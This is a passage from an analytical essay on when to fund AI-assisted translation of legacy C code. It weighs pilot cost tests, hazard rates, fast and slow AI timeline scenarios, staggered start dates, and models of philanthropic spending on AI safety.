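The test should measure the cost of a translation that people would trust. Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that the two programs behave the same than to translate the code, partly because old code often lacks good tests. TRACTOR's first evaluations used small C programs written for the evaluations, and Wallach thought it too early to pick winners from them. Success on such programs is weak evidence of what it will cost to translate an old network library.

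Bradley and Sastry would begin with parsing libraries (code that reads incoming data), network protocols and system utilities, and prefer libraries with enough tests to check the result. That is a sensible order for the work, since Wallach estimates that handwritten parsers are arguably the source of 80% of the cataloged flaws in C and C++. Estimating L still takes a random sample, so a pilot should include both that sample and a few high-risk libraries to start reducing the exposure.

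The random part of the error can be small. If the standard deviation of the cost per line across libraries is twice the average, a sample of 100 libraries estimates that average with a standard error of about 20%, which is easily enough to tell $30 million from $300 million. At 10,000 lines each, those 100 libraries make up the 1% sample above.

Tewari advises favoring pilot work that will still be useful after a change of model. Test suites, equivalence checkers and knowledge of how maintainers react all qualify, but prompts tuned to one model mostly don't.

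### What result should start the full project

Tewari warns that a pilot without a rule for ending it can become a permanent expense, and asks companies to decide in advance what would lead to full deployment and what would end the pilot. Under the base formula, the team should start the full project when the price of the AI work falls to hB/g, which is $43 million in the worked example, or 43 cents a line. If the sample costs 30 cents a line, the project starts. If it costs $3, the team waits and prices the sample again each quarter. If the price falls tenfold a year, the project would start after ten months.

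The trigger price can also change with news about the threat. It rises to 87 cents a line at a hazard of 10% a year and to $1.74 at 20%. A funder can agree now on these prices and on the evidence that would justify switching from one to the next, such as a freely downloadable model that completes attacks only closed models could complete before.

The trigger also depends on how fast the price falls, and it is 91 cents if the price falls threefold a year. A deadline is still useful, because for a $300 million job with a constant hazard, no steady rate of decline justifies waiting more than 13 months. That limit doesn't apply to sudden price drops. If a release next month would halve a $43 million bill, waiting for it would save about $22 million and add $8 million in expected losses.

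The second rule, for ending the project, should depend mainly on adoption, since token prices will probably keep falling. External security testing, adoption work and administration cost about $37 million in the updated budget. If only one user in twenty installs the new libraries, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the libraries prevent about $5 million of expected loss a year and take more than seven years to repay even those fixed costs. The pilot should therefore offer its first translated libraries to maintainers. Maintainers will respond slowly, so this trial should run alongside the cost test and not delay the start.

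Approvals can take longer than any of these tests. DARPA often explores an idea with a small project, typically under $1 million, before it funds a larger program, and it may cut teams that perform badly. Wallach proposed the idea behind TRACTOR in December 2022, and the program began two and a half years later, in June 2025. If expected losses are $100 million a year, a delay that long adds about $250 million, roughly ten times what the test is worth. A funder can avoid the delay by approving the pilot and the full project together and releasing the rest of the money when the sample meets the trigger price. Bradley and Sastry make a similar proposal, to tie federal funding to milestones such as securing code that government software depends on.

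## Hedging across fast and slow AI timelines

A team can run a pilot to learn what a translation costs, but not how fast AI will advance over the next ten years. The price decline and the hazard both depend on that pace. The team can still hedge by picking a start date that does tolerably well whether AI advances quickly or slowly, or by starting different parts of the project at different times.

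### How far apart the forecasts are

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord compares several well-known forecasts. They describe slightly different events, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecaster | Event | Median or most likely date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (early 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | Almost certainly by 2030 |
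| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 | |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of technology | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil | AI that can do all remote work | 2045 | |

Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and Erdil co-founded Epoch AI. The ranges for Kokotajlo and Ord are 80% intervals, so each puts a 10% chance on a date before the range and 10% on a date after it.

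Forecasters keep revising these dates as evidence comes in. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. Ord also cites an essay in which Helen Toner writes that a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT, and that many people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI within that time.

In August, Mowshowitz cited a count in *AI #181* in which 19 of the 24 events that *AI 2027* had placed in 2026 had already happened. Three months later, in *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. He added that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had gone on Patel's podcast to warn about the pace of progress.

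Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree, and nobody is in a good position to rule out the others' views. Most forecasters also give wide ranges themselves, with a peak in the next few years and a long tail after it. The crowd's central estimate moves a lot too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a period of five years.

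### Why one date makes a bad plan

Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. Ord divides the same distribution by US presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to all later terms. A planner who prepares only for the most likely term will probably have prepared for the wrong one.

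A defense timed to be ready on the median forecast date has a 50% chance of being late. Planning around that date also rules out work that would become useful only later, even though half of the probability falls after it.

Ord uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect, to show why such work is still worth considering. He sees roughly a one-in-five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, which has a median four years away, the book would keep less than half. The Great Refactor would take three to five years to roll out, so it faces a similar discount if its benefits end when AI transforms the world.

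Ord also warns against using the uncertainty as permission to pick a favorite date. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts think that is credible too.

### Two scenarios for the translation project

The planner can write down two scenarios and the cost of each start date in both, instead of a date. This new calculation uses illustrative values. AI prices fall 13-fold a year in the fast scenario, with a hazard of 20%, and 5-fold a year in the slow one, with a hazard of 1%. In both, L is $100 million, B is $2 billion, AI can already do the work, and the rollout is short enough to ignore.

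In the fast scenario, delay initially adds $400 million a year in expected losses and saves $256 million a year on the work, so the team should start now. In the slow scenario, it adds $20 million a year and saves $161 million, and the best wait is 15.5 months. The table gives total costs in millions of dollars, using the exact chance of arrival. The last column gives the larger of the two regrets.

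| Start | Cost if fast | Cost if slow | Average if fast is 15% likely | Average if fast is 30% likely | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| After 2.4 months | 138 | 76 | 86 | 95 | 38 |
| After 6 months | 218 | 55 | 79 | 104 | 118 |
| After 12 months | 370 | 40 | 89 | 139 | 270 |
| After 15.5 months | 460 | 38 | 101 | 165 | 360 |

If the project can start only today or 15.5 months from now, starting today has the lower expected cost when the fast scenario is at least 15% likely. The threshold is low because waiting costs $360 million more than starting today in the fast scenario and saves only $62 million in the slow one.

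Considering intermediate start dates weakens the case for starting today. The best single date is 11 months away if the fast scenario is 5% likely, six months away at 15% and 2.3 months away at 30%. Starting today is best only if the fast scenario is at least about as likely as the slow one. Ord gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If the fast scenario has that probability, the best date is about four and a half months away, though his estimate corresponds only loosely to the fast scenario.

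Averaging the best start dates for the two scenarios gives a poor plan. The average date is almost eight months from now. If the two scenarios are equally likely, starting then costs $155 million on average, compared with $100 million for starting today.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

People who disagree as much as Patel and Erdil won't agree on the odds of each scenario. *Minimax regret* doesn't use those odds. It selects the start date with the smallest worst-case regret. Here that date is 2.4 months away, and the regret is $38 million whichever scenario occurs.

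Minimax regret still implies a probability, because a planner who gives the fast scenario about a 30% chance would choose the same date. The result also depends on which scenarios the planner includes. Adding one with a 50% hazard and the fast price decline moves the date to within a month of today, however unlikely that scenario is. Minimax regret is therefore useful mainly as a check. A team that prefers a date far from 2.4 months should be able to explain why it gives the fast scenario a probability very different from 30%.

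Another approach is to weight each scenario by both its likelihood and how much the work could change it. The cost model already does part of this, because B includes only harm that the defense would prevent. Suppose the threat strikes only once and the rollout takes three years. In the fast scenario, the attack then has a 45% chance of coming before the new libraries are in use, even if the team starts today. A year of delay therefore costs about $220 million instead of $400 million, and the best start moves from today to a little over three weeks from now.

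If there is no agreed dollar value for a catastrophe, the planner can weight each scenario by its probability times the risk reduction per dollar in that scenario. If the fast scenario has a 20% chance and a dollar reduces risk three times as much there as in the slow one, the fast scenario should get 43% of the weight in the decision.

Whether a dollar does more in the fast world is a matter of judgment. Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics shift toward short timelines by more than the raw probabilities suggest, because people are least prepared for an early arrival and safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. But he thinks that professionals who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than hedging, and so may undervalue projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field. His example of such a project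 is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage charitable giving and which now has more than 10,000 members.

A team might also do better by reviewing its plan than by fixing a date. If the fast scenario has a 15% chance, the best fixed date has an expected cost of $79 million. That would fall to $55 million if the team could tell after three months which scenario it was in and then followed the best plan for it. The $55 million is an optimistic limit because prices would fall 47% over one quarter in the fast scenario and 33% in the slow one, and real prices move in steps large enough to hide the difference.

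### Starting with the most exposed code

Most of the loss from a bad choice comes from giving all the code the same start date. A planner can instead use a separate rule to decide when to start each group of libraries.

With a constant hazard, work on a part should start now if the part's avoidable loss per dollar of AI work is more than g/h. That threshold is about 13 in the fast scenario, 161 in the slow one, and 46 with a 15% chance of the fast scenario. The table divides the 100 million lines into four groups, using an invented but plausible concentration of risk.

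| Part of the code | Price today | Avoidable loss | Loss per dollar | Start if fast | Start if slow | Start if fast is 15% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed tenth | $10 million | $1,000 million | 100 | Now | 4 months | Now |
| Next fifth | $20 million | $600 million | 30 | Now | 13 months | 3 months |
| Next three tenths | $30 million | $300 million | 10 | 1 month | 21 months | 11 months |
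| Last four tenths | $40 million | $100 million | 2.5 | 8 months | 31 months | 22 months |

The order of the parts is the same in every column. The pace of AI affects all the dates, but not which part has the greatest potential loss per dollar. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can therefore agree on which part to start with. The handwritten parsers that Wallach singled out probably belong near the top of the order.

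The staggered plan in the last column costs $53 million on average, $26 million less than the best single date. It costs $135 million in the fast scenario and $38 million in the slow one, which is as low as the best single date achieves in the slow scenario. If progress turns out to be fast, work on the most exposed code is already under way. The plan also does slightly better than the single-date team that learns its scenario after three months, without requiring that information.

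The ranking depends on several assumptions:

- **The same hazard applies to every part.** If attackers target some libraries more than others, the planner should rank by hB per dollar.
- **Losses add up.** An attacker who finds one library secure may move on to the next unprotected one. Translating the most exposed tenth would then prevent less than half of the loss, and the remaining parts should move earlier.
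- **Money is the constraint.** If the team is short of engineers instead, it should rank the parts by avoidable loss per week of engineering time.
- **The parts are independent.** Test tools and relationships with maintainers serve all the parts, so that work should come before any of them.

### From one project to a budget

A funder with many projects can rank them the same way, but it also has to decide how much of its capital to spend each year and how much to invest for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder that controls all the money set aside for AI risk.

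The funder's capital M earns a return r. It can buy research, such as technical knowledge and trained researchers, or influence over the companies that develop AI. Let x be yearly spending on research and y yearly spending on influence, both in millions of dollars. With Cook's baseline guesses, the stocks of capital, research (R) and influence (I) change each year by

M′ = rM − x − y

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03·R

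I′ = y^0.2 · I^0.3 · c(t) − 0.25·I

The exponents below one mean that returns diminish quickly. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research that year, so saving everything for a final rush is inefficient. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years if nobody maintains it, and the factor c(t) falls as other groups compete for influence. High returns favor saving. The return r starts at 20% a year, roughly how fast the funding community's money had been growing, and drops toward 8.5%.

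The two stocks combine into a preparedness score S. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness,

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance and l sets how steep the curve is. The funder chooses x and y over time to maximize the integral of Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−dt), where p(t) is the probability density of AGI's arrival and d is a 2% discount for other disasters. No formula solves this, so Cook and Corlouer searched for the best schedule numerically, and they warn that the search doesn't always find it.

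The table shows the best average spending per year from 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. Earlier arrival dates raise the rate in every row, but a harder problem raises it only when AGI is near. With decades left, the funder does better to let its money grow until it can pay for enough preparedness to reach the steep part of the curve, where each dollar matters most.

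The same shape explains when it makes sense to bet on a scenario one thinks unlikely. A funder who expects AGI soon should save for a late arrival only in unusual cases, mainly when success is out of reach now but achievable within a few decades. A funder who expects AGI late should still spend heavily now if influence is essential and quickly fades or becomes expensive.

Each of these schedules assumes one timeline. To hedge, Cook drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges and looked for the plan that did best on average. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples and calls the results preliminary.

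The model's inputs, about 40 of them, are guesses. Cook reports thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The starting capital of $4 billion came from an estimate of the community's wealth that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the month after publication. With a tenth of that starting capital, the best plan is to spend more slowly.

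### How much the forecast matters

In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) asked what a funder gains by improving its forecast. The funder divides its credence between a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. If it is nearly certain of the medium timeline, becoming convinced of the short one and changing its plan raises its chance of success by 35% to 40%. The opposite change raises it by about 20%. But changing its credence by less than ten percentage points gains almost nothing, and even moving from 40% to 60% gains very little. When safety is hard, a funder who is wrongly certain of a short timeline gains the most from better forecasts.

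The translation project gives similar results. A team that plans for a 15% chance of the fast scenario when the right figure is 30% starts at six months instead of 2.3 and loses about $9 million. But a team that rules out the fast scenario loses $360 million if that scenario occurs. Checking that the plan doesn't depend on an extreme forecast is therefore more useful than adjusting the forecast by a few points.

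### Problems with the spending model

An economist who also models the timing of philanthropy found an error in how Cook and Corlouer handle the final months. Their model allows for a *fire alarm*, a moment when everyone learns that AGI is close and the funder can spend quickly. Cook lowered the exponent on research from 0.3 to 0.05 to make spending less productive after the alarm, but whether this works depends on the unit of money. If spending of $500,000 a year is counted in dollars, the lower exponent cuts research output from 51 units to 2. If it is counted in millions of dollars, the lower exponent raises output from 0.81 units to 0.97.

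Cook accepted the point and planned to use one exponent with a separate multiplier. He noted that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, so this error doesn't affect them. The economist had read only parts of the model closely, but thought it had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

The same critic objected more broadly that treating the choice as an optimization makes sense for someone who controls all the money, but a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond. The problem then becomes a game, which is much harder to solve. Cook thought that AI risk funders share a goal closely enough for the optimization to work.

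The model also leaves out research by everyone else, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It treats safety research as independent of progress in AI. The baseline also omits the falling price of AI labor, since a dollar buys no more research in 2030 than in 2022.

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens reached lower rates with a simpler model. A group of donors decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research. The arrival date of AGI and the amount of research needed are both uncertain, and the model gives each a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail. In the model, everyone dies if the research is insufficient when AGI arrives. Otherwise, the donors benefit from their remaining money.

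If the median arrival date is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. If the median is a century away, the donors should spend nothing for 50 years. The rate never rises above 5%, compared with 35% in Cook and Corlouer's most urgent case.

Two assumptions probably account for most of the gap. Dickens assumes donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so they lose nothing by waiting and then spending a lot at once. He also assigns value to money left over after AGI. In an earlier draft without that value, donors spent a much larger share of their money each decade, and sometimes all of it. Cook guessed in a later comment that capital probably won't be useful after superintelligence, which would favor giving more aggressively.

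### Whether to save money for AI labor

In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast episode, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson made the case for saving most philanthropic money to spend on AI labor during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI speeds up its own progress by doing AI research. They think donors who expect an explosion could plausibly multiply their money 10- to 100-fold by investing now, because the market hasn't priced it in. Charities can't grow quickly today because hiring is slow, but AI that fully replaces human workers would remove that limit. Donors could then direct AI researchers to neglected work such as pathogen defense, information security and AI interpretability. In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029.

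They also discuss reasons for doubt. New money may crowd out the savings, donors may lose their original values over a long wait, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities. MacAskill worries most that large-scale giving might depend on learning from real-world experience, which AI labor can't speed up. They think the argument is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill and Mia Taylor returned to buying AI labor during the explosion, and to how donors might spend money after it, in Forethought's October 2026 episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*.

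Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that the figure should be 30% to 50%. It argues that a donor's savings won't grow relative to other donors' money, because other future donors already hold AI stocks and their wealth will multiply too. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all funding. If the donor waits for a tenfold return, others will be giving a trillion dollars a year, and the donor's $10 billion will be only about 1% of the total. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also forecasts historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving to AI safety. Manifund adds that new organizations and donors both need years of practice, so giving money now creates better opportunities later.

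Mowshowitz disagrees about the hazard and about what money will be worth afterwards. He thinks anyone who expects an explosion soon should spend as fast as possible to make it go well, because by the time the savings are available, humanity will either have lost or be winning with abundant funding. Investing in AI might also bring the danger sooner. He accepts hedging across possible futures, but calls investing in AI to give more later "a really bad bet".

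Carol N (2026), who wrote Manifund's reply, commented below it that the difference between MacAskill and Mowshowitz comes from another input, which is how much futures in which humanity survives vary in quality. MacAskill thinks they vary enormously, so steering toward the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. On that view the avoidable loss is largest during and after the explosion, when a donor may have more influence over the outcome. Another commenter, Denkenberger, pointed to projects that can't wait, such as growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to rise sharply as AGI approaches.

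An AI safety researcher estimates that almost $100 billion may be available for AI safety, mostly from Anthropic, while non-profits in the field use about $1 billion a year. Someone the researcher consulted put the total at $40 billion. The remaining opportunities are already several times worse than the average, and doubling the spending would roughly halve the value of an extra dollar again. Donors might be able to spend almost any amount on AI labor during an intelligence explosion, but it is very uncertain whether they could spend $10 billion or more of it well. The researcher still recommends spending more now because so much other money is coming. This recommendation doesn't depend on the researcher's guess that good investments could more than double in a year.

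In the start-date formula, an investment return adds to g, because savings that grow buy even more AI labor later. If savings multiply 100-fold in three years, the top of MacAskill and Davidson's range, a year of waiting in the fast scenario is initially worth $410 million instead of $256 million. That is barely more than the $400 million in expected losses, so it justifies waiting only a few days. With a 10-fold return, the team should start now. Even with returns this high, the team needs an estimate of the hazard to decide when to start.

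The Great Refactor would cost $100 million, about a tenth of a percent of the money that the safety researcher counted. A donor could therefore save nearly everything, as MacAskill suggests, and still pay to start on the most exposed code today.
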